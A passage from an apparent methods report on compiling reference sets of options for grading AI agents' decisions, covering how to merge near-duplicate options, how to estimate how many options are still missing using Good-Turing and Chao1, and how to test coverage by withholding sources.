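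Compilers who use a strict test of interchangeability can expect more consistent decisions but also more near-duplicates. In *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, Turney and Mohammad (2014) labeled pairs of words under two definitions of when one word implies another. They agreed on 89% of labels when they asked whether one word could substitute for the other, and on 81% under a broader definition. But the substitution test left out many pairs that they thought should count.

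Compound and conditional plans could also make the list much longer. The four feasible options for the late delivery can be combined in 11 ways, and there are 12 ways to choose one and name another as a fallback. The compilers should keep the combinations that a source proposed, but not construct the rest.

### Comparing descriptions by machine

The cheapest method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Hivemind study used to compare models' answers. The compilers compute an embedding for each description, then measure how similar two embeddings $x$ and $y$ are:

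$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

One method merges two descriptions when their similarity score is above a threshold, such as 0.9. But two texts can score high just because they share a topic and most of their words. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared correct answers with copies in which only the key fact was different, and found an average similarity of 0.91. In an example from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an instruction to withhold a study drug and an instruction to administer it scored 0.96. "Accept the late delivery" and "refuse the late delivery" could easily be merged into one option in the same way.

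Frias also tried five thresholds taken from existing software and recommendations. Their balanced accuracy, which weights matching and non-matching pairs equally, ranged from 45% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The test sets were small and had a single annotator, but other evidence suggests that similarity is a weak guide. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the similarity score was higher for a pair with the same idea than for a pair with different ideas in typically only 73% of comparisons.

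A threshold that suits one embedding model may be useless for another. The model used in *HindSight* (2026) gives pairs of texts about AI similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.9 would merge nearly all of them. Small changes to the threshold also affect the grouping. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groupings of short answers with one person's grouping. On questions with several different answers, the embedding method matched the person's grouping on 82% of pairs at a strict setting and 66% at a loose one.

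Embeddings can also split ideas too finely. When Deng and colleagues linked fitness ideas whose similarity exceeded a threshold, 98.8% of the human ideas counted as separate concepts, although many had fallen into the same categories. Tuning the threshold on labeled examples should help. *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (2025) reports 83% agreement with human labels on 84 pairs of ideas, but the researchers chose the threshold using those same pairs.

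A single similarity score can't show where two ideas differ. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has a model break each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation, then compares these parts separately. Twelve engineers judged which of two variants was closer to an original idea. In the 233 cases where a majority picked one of the variants, the structured method matched the majority's choice 87% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for embeddings of the whole idea. It did worst, at 69%, when the variants differed only in implementation, as air freight and an express truck would in the late delivery example.

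Another method uses entailment. One text entails another if the second follows from the first. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give a small model a question and two answers, and the model classifies the relation between the answers as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They repeat the test with the answers swapped and group them only if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test as answers to a question about the capital of France.

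Kuhn and colleagues use these groups to calculate semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its meaning rather than its wording:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

$p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 when each wording counts separately and 0.33 when the first two are grouped together. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to detect answers that are arbitrary and wrong. In a pool of options, low semantic entropy would mean that the sources kept proposing the same few options.

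Entailment has a big advantage over similarity because entailment has a direction. "The agent air freights the parts" entails "the agent pays for faster shipping", but the reverse isn't true, so the compilers learn that the second description is a broader version of the first. They should write the options as statements like these, since a command is neither true nor false, so it can't entail anything.

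Entailment agrees well with human judgment on short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5% on two sets of questions. McCabe and colleagues found agreement of 84% to 85% on questions with several answers. *SePer* (2025) reports that entailment agreed with human labels much better than word matching did, and almost as well as GPT-4 did.

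Options are usually longer than these answers, and extra detail causes errors. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. "Air freight the parts on Monday evening" doesn't follow from "air freight the parts", so a strict test would treat them as different options even if the day didn't matter. *VISTA* (2026) prompts the model to ignore differences in detail, which would help here but could also merge air freight with faster shipping in general.

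A larger model can judge pairs directly if the compilers give it the decision record, the equivalence rule and both descriptions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare summaries of research ideas one part at a time, then decide whether the whole idea was the same. Three people judged 40 of the same pairs. The model agreed with their majority on whether the proposed approaches matched in 87.5% of pairs, but on whether the motivations matched in only 70%. The approach matters most when comparing options, because the decision record already fixes the goal.

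Across five runs, the model's verdicts agreed with each other 90% of the time on approach and 77% on motivation. The order in which the model sees two descriptions can also affect its verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes research in which swapping two responses changed a model's verdict about which was better, mostly when they were close in quality. The compilers should therefore ask the model about each pair in both orders and send any pair with conflicting answers to a person.

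Small trained models are cheaper to run but seem less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 1,000 labeled pairs and tested it on 100 more. Their paper reports 79% accuracy in the main text but 71% in the appendix. By contrast, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites about 94% accuracy for larger models grouping short factual answers. Their most common mistake was putting wordy refusals in separate groups.

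The last method maps each description to a fixed vocabulary. Hospitals do this with clinical codes, which give "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same code. For the late delivery, a coder could record where the parts come from, how they travel and whether the customers' dates change. "Fly the parts in" would become "original supplier, air, dates unchanged", and any description with the same codes would count as the same option. To get a list of broader options, the compilers could leave out the transport code.

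But some options won't fit these codes, such as offering customers a similar part, and an "other" category would merge that option with every other unusual idea. There is also little evidence about how well people and models would agree on codes for options. Zhong and colleagues use a fixed list of five types of research contribution, but they didn't ask their annotators to check those labels. Compilers who use codes should measure agreement on their own pool.

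Whichever method they choose, the compilers don't need to compare all 484,620 pairs. Zhong and colleagues compare each document only with its five nearest neighbors, which they find with a mix of word matching and embeddings. For 985 proposals, that would leave at most 4,925 pairs for a model to judge. This is a good use of embeddings, because a misleadingly high score only adds one comparison.

### When the judgments contradict each other

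Suppose plan A is to air freight all 400 units, plan B is to air freight 300 and let the rest arrive late, and plan C is to air freight only 200. A judge might match A with B and B with C, since each pair differs by only 100 units, but decide that A and C are different. No grouping is consistent with all three judgments. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each group. They acknowledge in their appendix that such contradictions can happen, although this method assumes they don't.

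Different clustering methods deal with the contradiction differently.

| How the method forms groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge everything connected by a chain of matches | A, B and C together |
| Compare with the first member of each group, starting with A | A and B together, C alone |
| Compare with the first member of each group, starting with B | A, B and C together |
| Require every pair in a group to match | A and B together, or B and C together |

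Suppose answer B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. Deng and colleagues and *VISTA* merge along chains, so all three answers end up in one group. *Propaganda AI* (2025) compares each answer with a group's first member, so the order of the answers can change the result. Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with a random member of each group, so if A and B were already together, C would join them half the time.

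Chains are dangerous in a large pool. Suppose there are 20 descriptions of air freight and 20 of the second supplier, which makes 400 pairs across the two options. If a judge wrongly matches 1% of such pairs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 0.98$$

A single false match is enough to merge two options. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) instead uses spectral clustering, which finds groups with many matches within them and few between them, so one false match has much less influence.

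The compilers can also count the contradictions. *TrustJudge* (2025) does this for judgments of quality by calculating how often A ties with B and B ties with C but A doesn't tie with C. Using a better model may not remove these cases. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites research that found that ties accounted for 85% to 90% of contradictions in rankings, and that more capable judges weren't always more consistent.

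The safest approach for a reference option set is to require every pair in a group to match and have a person settle the contradictions. Often the matching rule needs more detail. For example, if the compilers decide that plans differ when they fill different customer orders on time, A, B and C may turn out to be three separate options.

### A procedure for merging

The compilers should write the rule before they see the pool, then add examples as difficult cases come up. For the late delivery, it could read:

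- Merge two descriptions if a manager who had approved one would let the agent carry out the other without asking again.
- Ignore differences in wording, reasons, software tools and freight carriers.
- Keep descriptions separate if they differ in where the parts come from, how they travel or which orders will be on time.
- Keep a compound, conditional or postponed plan separate from its parts if it states the quantities, the condition or the date.

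The list should have two levels of detail, like the branches and twigs of the Oklahoma tree. For example, "speed up the original shipment" is a broad option, with air freight and an express truck as detailed options under it. An agent that says only "pay for faster shipping" gets credit for the broad option, but the grader doesn't assume that it meant air freight. Only the detailed options need values.

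Two people should then apply the rule independently to a sample of pairs. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because most pairs are obviously different. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each person merges 20 of 200 pairs, but only 12 of those pairs are the same. They agree on 184 pairs, or 92%. Chance would give 82%, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

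A kappa of about 0.8 is a reasonable target. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people who rated the accuracy of answers had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and the models that behaved most like them scored between 0.78 and 0.82. Matching options may be harder. The kappa calculated from Zhong and colleagues' figures is 0.75 for whether two research problems matched, but only 0.40 for motivation. If kappa is low, the compilers should clarify the rule and test it on new pairs.

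The sample needs plenty of close calls. Zhong and colleagues' model found the same idea in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of proposals and published papers, so a random sample would have been almost entirely easy cases. They instead chose pairs so that about half matched on each part. The compilers can do the same, but they should report how they chose the sample, because kappa depends on the mix of cases.

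When two people still disagree after discussing a pair, they should keep the descriptions separate by default and mark them as possible duplicates, because merging two entries later is easier than noticing that one entry contains two options.

Over-merging often shows up when experts try to value an entry. If "get the parts elsewhere" covers the second supplier, the sister plant and the broker, the experts will ask which one it means, or their values will cluster around both 70 and 85. The screening tests will also give mixed results, because the agent can't use the broker. If the compilers value the whole entry at 85, an agent that orders from the second supplier will appear to have made the best choice.

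An over-split list has separate entries for the same option, such as "air freight the parts", "fly the parts in" and "book air cargo". Their values are nearly identical, and nobody can explain how carrying out one would differ from carrying out another. Duplicates can distort grades and make the sources seem to have missed more options than they did. The compilers should therefore estimate the number of missing options twice, once with the possible duplicates separate and once with them merged.

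## Estimating how many options are still missing

After merging, the compilers know how many times each option came up. Suppose they ran a model on the late delivery in 60 separate sessions and asked for one option each time. Merging reduces the 60 proposals to 9 distinct options.

| Times proposed | 20 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

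The three options in the last column are singletons, meaning they came up exactly once. The number of singletons is $f_1 = 3$, and the number of doubletons, the options that came up exactly twice, is $f_2 = 2$. Each singleton would be missing from the list if one run had gone differently. When there are several such options, the 60 runs probably missed others.

### The chance that the next proposal is new

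Take any one of the 60 proposals and pretend it arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 59 named the same option, which means only if it was a singleton. That is true of 3 proposals in 60, so the chance that one more run produces something new is about 5%. This chance is the missing mass, and the rest is the coverage measured by probability:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{3}{60} = 0.95$$

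This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. If a run proposes option $x$ with probability $p_x$, the expected missing mass after $n$ runs is $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n$. The expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, which is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ runs, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

That bias is tiny, but chance can shift the estimate noticeably. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) summarizes proofs that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the random error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the sample had happened to contain one singleton or six instead of three, the estimated coverage would have been 0.98 or 0.90. Lee and Böhme derived an estimator with almost no bias, but it varied too much to be practical. They then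 wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample, which cut the mean squared error by about 20%. The simple formula is good enough for a list of options.

A coverage of 0.95 means that the options on the list account for 95% of the probability. The missing 5% could belong to one option or be spread over a hundred, so the list doesn't necessarily have 95% of the options.

### A minimum for the number missing

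To estimate a count, the compilers can use Chao1, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. With $S$ distinct options on the list, it is

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 9 + \frac{9}{4} = 11.25$$

so about two options are missing. That is a minimum, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Let $f_0$ be the number of options that never came up. The expected values are

$$E[f_0]=\sum_x (1-p_x)^n \qquad E[f_1]=n\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1} \qquad E[f_2]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_x p_x^2(1-p_x)^{n-2}$$

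By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two sums. Rearranging gives

$$E[f_0] \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}$$

The first factor is 0.98 for 60 runs, and Chao1 leaves it out. The two sides are equal only if every option is equally likely to come up. The more the options differ in how likely they are to come up, the more of them can be missing beyond the minimum.

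Suppose there were a hundred other options, besides those already counted, that each came up once in 10,000 runs. Each run would have a 1% chance of producing one of them, and there is a 55% chance that 60 runs would produce none. The compilers would then have the same table and the same estimate of 11.25. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) quotes Good making this point about animals in 1953. He thought one could usually give only a lower bound for the number of species, because there might always be a great many extremely rare ones.

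Other formulas give other totals for the same 60 runs.

| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Treat all options as equally likely | 9.0 |
| Divide the length of the list by the coverage | 9.5 |
| Chao1 | 11.25 |
| Chao92 | 12.6 |

The first method solves $S = N(1-e^{-n/N})$ for the total $N$. If nine options were equally likely, each would come up six or seven times in 60 runs, so the formula leaves almost no room for a tenth. It's clearly wrong here, where one option came up 20 times and three came up once. Chao92, which Trushkowsky and colleagues preferred, starts from the second method and adds a term for how unevenly the proposals fall:

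$$\hat S_{\text{Chao92}} = \frac{S}{\hat C} + \frac{n(1-\hat C)}{\hat C}\,\hat\gamma^2$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ estimates the standard deviation of the options' probabilities divided by their mean. It is zero if all options are equally likely and about 1 in this example.

Chao1 is undefined when there are no doubletons, which is a practical problem for short lists. The usual fix replaces the last term with $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, which gives a total of 10 here. Sensible formulas give totals from 9.5 to 12.6, so the compilers can't justify an estimate much more precise than "probably a few more."

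### The equivalence rule changes the answer

All these figures depend on which proposals the compilers counted as the same option. A finer rule, applied to the same 60 proposals, would count two proposals as different options if they used different freight carriers or order sizes.

| | Coarser rule | Finer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct options | 9 | 14 |
| Singletons | 3 | 8 |
| Doubletons | 2 | 3 |
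| Coverage by probability | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Chao1 | 11.25 | 24.7 |

The estimated minimum number of missing options rose from about 2 to about 11, even though the model had not changed. Chao1 is especially sensitive to the number of singletons because it squares that number.

A single merging mistake can do nearly as much damage. If the compilers list two matching descriptions of one doubleton as separate options, the list has 10 options, including 5 singletons and 1 doubleton, and Chao1 rises from 11.25 to 22.5. It is worth having a person check every singleton against the rest of the list before calculating the estimate.

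The compilers also have to screen out infeasible options before making the estimate, because otherwise it would include infeasible options that nobody has proposed yet. If two of the three singletons turn out to be infeasible, 58 proposals and 7 options remain, with one singleton. The coverage is 0.98 and Chao1 is 7.25.

### Estimates from lists

The formulas so far assume independent proposals, so a whole list from an expert or a model has to count as one sample. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes the standard model for this kind of data. Each option has its own probability of being on any given list, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

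Chao2 is the version of Chao1 for lists. With $m$ lists, $Q_1$ options that are on exactly one list and $Q_2$ that are on exactly two,

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}} = S + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

Suppose 12 experts name 20 distinct options, of which 6 appear on only one list and 4 on exactly two. The estimated total is 20 + (11/12) × 36/8, or about 24.1. Like Chao1, this method estimates the number of options, and the result is a minimum. Unlike Chao1, it counts an option once per list, however many times that list repeats it. If one run proposes both "fly the parts in" and "book air cargo", and no other list includes air freight, the option belongs in $Q_1$, not $Q_2$.

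With only two lists, the compilers can use capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose the experts' combined list has 12 options, the models' list has 10, and 8 are on both. The experts found 8 of the models' 10 options, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the options there are, their 12 options are 80% of the total:

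$$\hat N = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

The two lists together have 14 options, so about one is missing.

Capture-recapture works only if an option on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second list. If both sources favor the same options, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 25 options. Independent lists of 12 and 10 would share about 5, but if both sources favor the obvious options, the lists might share 8, and the formula would give a total of only 15. The estimate is too high when the sources specialize in different kinds of options. In Kostiuk and colleagues' study, the lists from people and models overlapped so little that capture-recapture would put the number of possible actions for an average request in the hundreds.

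### Whether to keep asking

The compilers may not need to know the total if they can predict what more sampling would bring. Trushkowsky and colleagues suggest this for open-ended lists, and one of the formulas they use for it combines the two estimates above. If $\hat w$ options are missing and share the missing mass equally, $m$ more runs should produce

$$\hat w\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\hat C}{\hat w}\right)^m\right]$$

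new ones. With 2.25 missing options and a coverage of 0.95, 30 more runs should add 1.1 options and 60 more should add 1.7. Under the finer equivalence rule, 30 runs should add 3.4. The compilers can weigh these gains against the work of merging and screening.

An older method does without an estimate of the total. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later showed that the answer is an alternating sum:

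$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots = 118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75$$

Chao1 would put the minimum number of species still unseen at 118²/(2 × 74), or 94, so the two results are compatible.

The alternating sum is much less reliable for a small sample. For the 60 runs, it predicts 3 new options in the next 60. If the two middle options had come up 14 and 12 times instead of 15 and 11, it would predict −1, even though how often a common option comes up should have almost nothing to do with how many rare ones are missing.

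Predicting further ahead makes this worse because the formula multiplies each $f_i$ by $t^i$, where $t$ is the ratio of new samples to old ones. At $t = 2$, a single option that came up 20 times would shift the prediction by more than a million.

Smoothed estimators fix this by giving less weight to the counts for common options. In a widely used version, the weight on $f_i$ is the probability of getting at least $i$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(t+1)$. With $k = 6$, options that came up seven or more times get zero weight. The prediction for the next 60 runs becomes 0.98 × 3 − 0.89 × 2, or about 1.2 new options.

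Orlitsky and colleagues proved that estimators of this kind work for values of $t$ up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method works reliably for much larger values on every distribution. The logarithm of 60 is about 4, so the compilers can make a rough prediction for the next hundred runs or so, but not for the next ten thousand.

### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

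1. Ask a model the same question many times.
2. Discard invalid answers, for example by checking theorem names against Wikipedia and other references.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count how many groups came up once, twice and so on.
5. Estimate how many more would appear with further questions.

These are almost the same steps as in building a reference option set, with screening in place of fact-checking.

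Li and colleagues asked each model for 20 theorems, up to 30,000 times. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But GPT-4o named more of its theorems only rarely, and adding the estimated number of unseen theorems put it ahead, with 1,189 to GPT-3.5's 1,064. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that when choosing sources, the model with the longest list after a trial run may not have the most left to contribute.

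To check the estimates, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close even when the hidden part was three times as large as the rest. But their published totals are for a hundred times as many further queries, far beyond the range they checked.

In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it might like. This is closer to listing options, because the answers didn't come from a fixed set. Most models named about 23% of the jobs they were estimated to be able to produce, whether they named 131 different jobs or 770. Li and colleagues see this as a tendency the models share, but the figure could also be so uniform because the estimator was extrapolated to a hundred times the sample size.

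Smaller samples need more caution. McCabe and colleagues used only ten answers to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. Under a simple assumption about how common each meaning is, ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. Their method makes two estimates and keeps the larger. The first divides the number of observed meanings by the coverage, and the second is based on how strongly the answers entail one another. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the coverage is zero and they use only the second estimate.

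McCabe and colleagues had no true number of meanings to compare the estimate with, so they tested how well it flagged wrong answers. It did as well as or better than most of the more complicated methods they tried. For an option set, ten runs might be enough to show that a decision has many possible answers, but not to determine how many.

### When contributors are not independent

Trushkowsky and colleagues tested the formulas on lists made by people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent for each item they added to a list, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The full length of some lists was already known, so the researchers could check the estimates against it.

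For the 50 US states, the estimates settled near the correct total after 150 answers, although it took an average of 225 answers to collect all 50. For the 192 members of the United Nations, the two Chao formulas were accurate on average but varied a lot between runs, sometimes rising well above the true number before coming back down. For ice cream flavors, the estimates never settled, because a few flavors were very popular and new ones kept appearing.

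The overestimates arose because a worker rarely gives the same answer twice, so new items arrive faster than the formulas allow for. This matters little if many people each contribute a few answers. In a simulation, the effect was small with more than nine or ten workers. But some workers gave far more answers than others. If one person supplied every answer without repeating any, every item would be a singleton, the coverage would be zero and the estimated total would be infinite.

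A single expert could have the same effect in the late delivery example. Suppose the compilers add six unusual suggestions from one expert to the 60 runs. The list then has 15 options, 9 of them singletons, and Chao1 rises from 11.25 to 35. The six suggestions belong on the list, but the estimate rises mostly because the compilers added them as six separate draws.

Trushkowsky and colleagues address this by limiting how many singletons any one worker adds to the calculation. They set the limit at the average number of singletons among the ten most active workers and never remove more than 40% of anyone's singletons. Limiting all of a worker's answers worked less well, because removing a repeated answer can turn someone else's doubleton into a singleton. The limit applies only to the estimate, so every option stays on the list.

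The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, occurs when contributors all favor the same answers, because they keep repeating the common items and the rare ones don't appear. Trushkowsky and colleagues found that very uneven distributions like this tend to produce underestimates.

Language models are prone to both errors. A run that lists ten options is like a worker who never repeats an answer, and Chao2 accounts for that. Similarity between models is harder to correct for because it doesn't show up in the counts. Suppose half of all experts would suggest offering customers a similar part that is already in stock, but the models suggest it only once in a thousand runs. Sixty runs would almost certainly miss it, and its absence would lower the models' coverage by only 0.001. The compilers could report a coverage of 0.99 and still have an even chance that the first expert they asked would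 suggest an option missing from their set.

Separate sessions of one model with one prompt fit the assumptions well, so the coverage figure is a trustworthy description of that model and prompt, but not of the decision itself. The compilers should therefore calculate and report coverage separately for each source. Adding similar models to the sample makes the combined figure look more reliable without broadening what it covers. Detecting this requires a direct test, such as withholding a source and seeing what it would have added, because no formula based on the counts can reveal it.

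### Counting an agent's paths

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Chao1 to the behavior of AI agents. The paper presents a system for checking whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse. One of the system's measures is how much of the agent's range of behavior the tests have exercised. This is the number of distinct decision paths observed divided by the Chao1 estimate of the total, where a decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run.

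If the 9 options were paths, coverage by number would be 9/11.25, or 80%. This can be very different from coverage by probability, which was 95% for the same data. The 80% is likely too high because Chao1 gives a minimum estimate of the total.

Coverage can also fall when testing succeeds in finding a new path. If run 61 found one, there would be 10 paths and 4 singletons, Chao1 would rise to 14, and coverage would fall to 71%. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and shows that the effect fades as tests accumulate. Compilers who track coverage should expect these dips and not treat them as a sign that something went wrong.

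To estimate missing options, though, the compilers would have to group the runs by what the agent was trying to do, rather than by path. Two agents that both borrow from the sister plant take different paths if one checks the stock figures before the order book and the other checks the order book first. And an agent that emails the sister plant to ask for stock may follow the same path as one that emails customers about the delay, even though these are different options.

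### How large a space of ideas can be

Kornish and Ulrich's *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011) is the most thorough attempt to measure a space of ideas. They collected five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, from students on product development and innovation courses. Each student worked alone and usually contributed five ideas. Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were identical or essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both agreed that they were.

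Repeats were rare. Of 290 ideas for products that college students might buy, 271 were distinct. Using the formula that treats all ideas as equally likely, Kornish and Ulrich estimated a total of 2,115 distinct ideas, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333. The estimates for the other broad topics were similar, and the highest was 2,735. For the narrowest topic, classroom technology, the estimate was 1,103. Every estimate rose by 4% to 10% when they allowed for some ideas being more common than others.

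The totals fall sharply when "the same" is defined more loosely. The table shows this for the 290 product ideas. The second row comes from applying Kornish and Ulrich's formula to their count of distinct ideas under a lower threshold, and the last two rows are their own estimates for broader groups.

| Ideas count as the same if | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters call them identical | 271 | 2,115 |
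| 50% of raters call them identical | 252 | about 1,000 |
| They meet the same specific need | 147 | 225 |
| They belong to the same general category | 88 | 103 |

A set of 290 ideas covered 85% of the estimated total at the level of general categories and 13% at the finest level. Compilers could reasonably aim to find nearly all the broad options for a decision and accept having only a sample of the detailed ones.

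Inventing a product is much less constrained than responding to a late delivery. The students' ideas didn't have to fit a budget, a deadline or an agent's permissions, so these totals aren't a guide to how long an option list should be.

### What the sources would never say

Kornish and Ulrich's totals are estimates of how many distinct ideas an unlimited number of similar people would produce. They point out that schoolchildren asked to invent surgical instruments would produce a different set of ideas from surgeons. The children's set might be nearly complete by every formula above even if it contained nothing a hospital could use.

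The same is true of every estimate in this section. Each covers only the options the sources would eventually propose if the compilers kept asking them in the same way, not everything the agent could have done. If none of the sources would ever propose splitting the order among nine small suppliers, that option contributes nothing to the singletons, the missing mass or Chao1.

They also count brilliant and useless options alike. This would matter a lot if the rarest ideas were usually the best, since those are the most likely to be missing. Kornish and Ulrich tested this by having other students rate each idea from 1 to 10 and comparing the ratings with the number of similar ideas. Ideas that had more similar ideas got significantly higher ratings in 5 of 10 tests and significantly lower ratings in none. But the correlations were very weak, at most 0.06, which suggests that rarity was no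 sign of quality. Kornish and Ulrich suggest that common ideas had a slight advantage because many people think of a solution when many people have the problem.

If rarity is unrelated to value, the chance that the best option is missing equals the share of options that are missing. For the 60 runs, the Chao1 estimate is that 2.25 of 11.25 options are missing, so the chance is about 20%. It would be lower if rare options tend to be worse, and higher if more options are missing than the Chao1 estimate, which is a minimum. The chance is 43% under the finer equivalence rule, but many of the extra options are variations on ones already listed, such as the same air freight with a different carrier, and missing the best variation would usually make a difference of only a few points.

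## Testing coverage by withholding sources and planting known options

The estimates in the previous section depend on assumptions about how the sources sample options. Compilers can also test the list directly by removing one source to see whether the grades change, hiding good options to see whether their own process finds them, or paying people to look for an option better than any on the list.

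### Leaving out one contributor

A search system that contributed to a pool has an advantage over a newcomer, because people have judged all its top results. In 1998 Justin Zobel devised what is now called the leave-out-uniques test to measure this advantage. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes the version that organizers use at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They remove every relevant document that only one team found, score all the systems again and compare the two rankings. If that team's systems fall far in the ranking, a future system of the same kind would probably get an unfairly low score.

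The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), tau was close to 0.99 when the organizers left out one run at a time. They also left out whole teams, which is a harder test because a team's runs are often very similar.

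Tau can be high even when one system's rank changes a lot. The organizers of a TREC collection on COVID-19 scored the first round of submissions twice, the second time with more judgments. Tau was 0.945 on one measure, but Voorhees reports a maximum drop of 33 places. The test can also reveal a serious problem. The unusual run that exposed the bias in Buckley and colleagues' pool would have lost 23% of its score if it hadn't contributed to the pool.

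### Old pools and new kinds of system

The leave-out-uniques test uses only the systems that existed when the pool was made. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested a collection from 1999 with five new runs, three of them from neural models. People judged 3,842 documents that the original pool had left out, and only 158 were relevant. Adding these judgments hardly changed the ranking of 134 runs (tau above 0.99). However, the best of the three neural models ranked only 51st, so the experiment doesn't show how the collection would score a new system much better than the old ones.

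Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues got a much worse result in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), using shallow pools made from only the top 10 results of each run. When the pools came from traditional systems, the rankings of neural systems had a tau of 0.68 with the full ranking on one measure and −0.12 on another. With pools from neural systems, the values were 0.84 and 0.64. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the pools. The 1999 pool used the top 100 results of 71 varied runs, some of which included manual searching.

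The searches by hand were the only source of 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents, and new pools that included the neural models recovered fewer than 100 of these. This suggests that adding more models won't make up for leaving out the experts. Yet tau stayed above 0.98 without the missing documents, so a collection can rank systems consistently even when it lacks about a fifth of the known relevant documents.

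Judgments can also go out of date. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) reports that new judgments for a 2019 collection left the overall ranking intact, though some models did substantially worse under them.

A missing item matters more in an option set than in these collections. The 1999 collection has about 95 relevant documents per topic, so losing one makes little difference. But a list of ten options could be missing its best one, which would change every grade.

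### Leaving out a model family

For a reference option set, the test has four steps:

1. Group the sources into families, such as all models from one company.
2. Remove the options that only one family proposed, and keep any that another source also found.
3. Grade every agent on the full list and on the shorter one, across all the decisions in the test.
4. Put the options back, repeat for the next family, and record tau and the largest fall in rank.

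Suppose three agents use models from companies A, B and C, and only A's models proposed the sister plant. Withholding A's proposals removes the sister plant from the pool. An agent that chooses it then gets a grade of 0, because anything outside the pool is graded as worthless, as in search evaluation.

| Agent | Choice | Grade on the full list | Grade without A's unique option |
|---|---|---|---|
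| A | Sister plant | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | Second supplier | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| C | Air freight | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Agent A falls from first to last, and tau is −0.33. If this happened across many decisions, an equally good agent from a company that hadn't contributed would probably get unfairly low grades.

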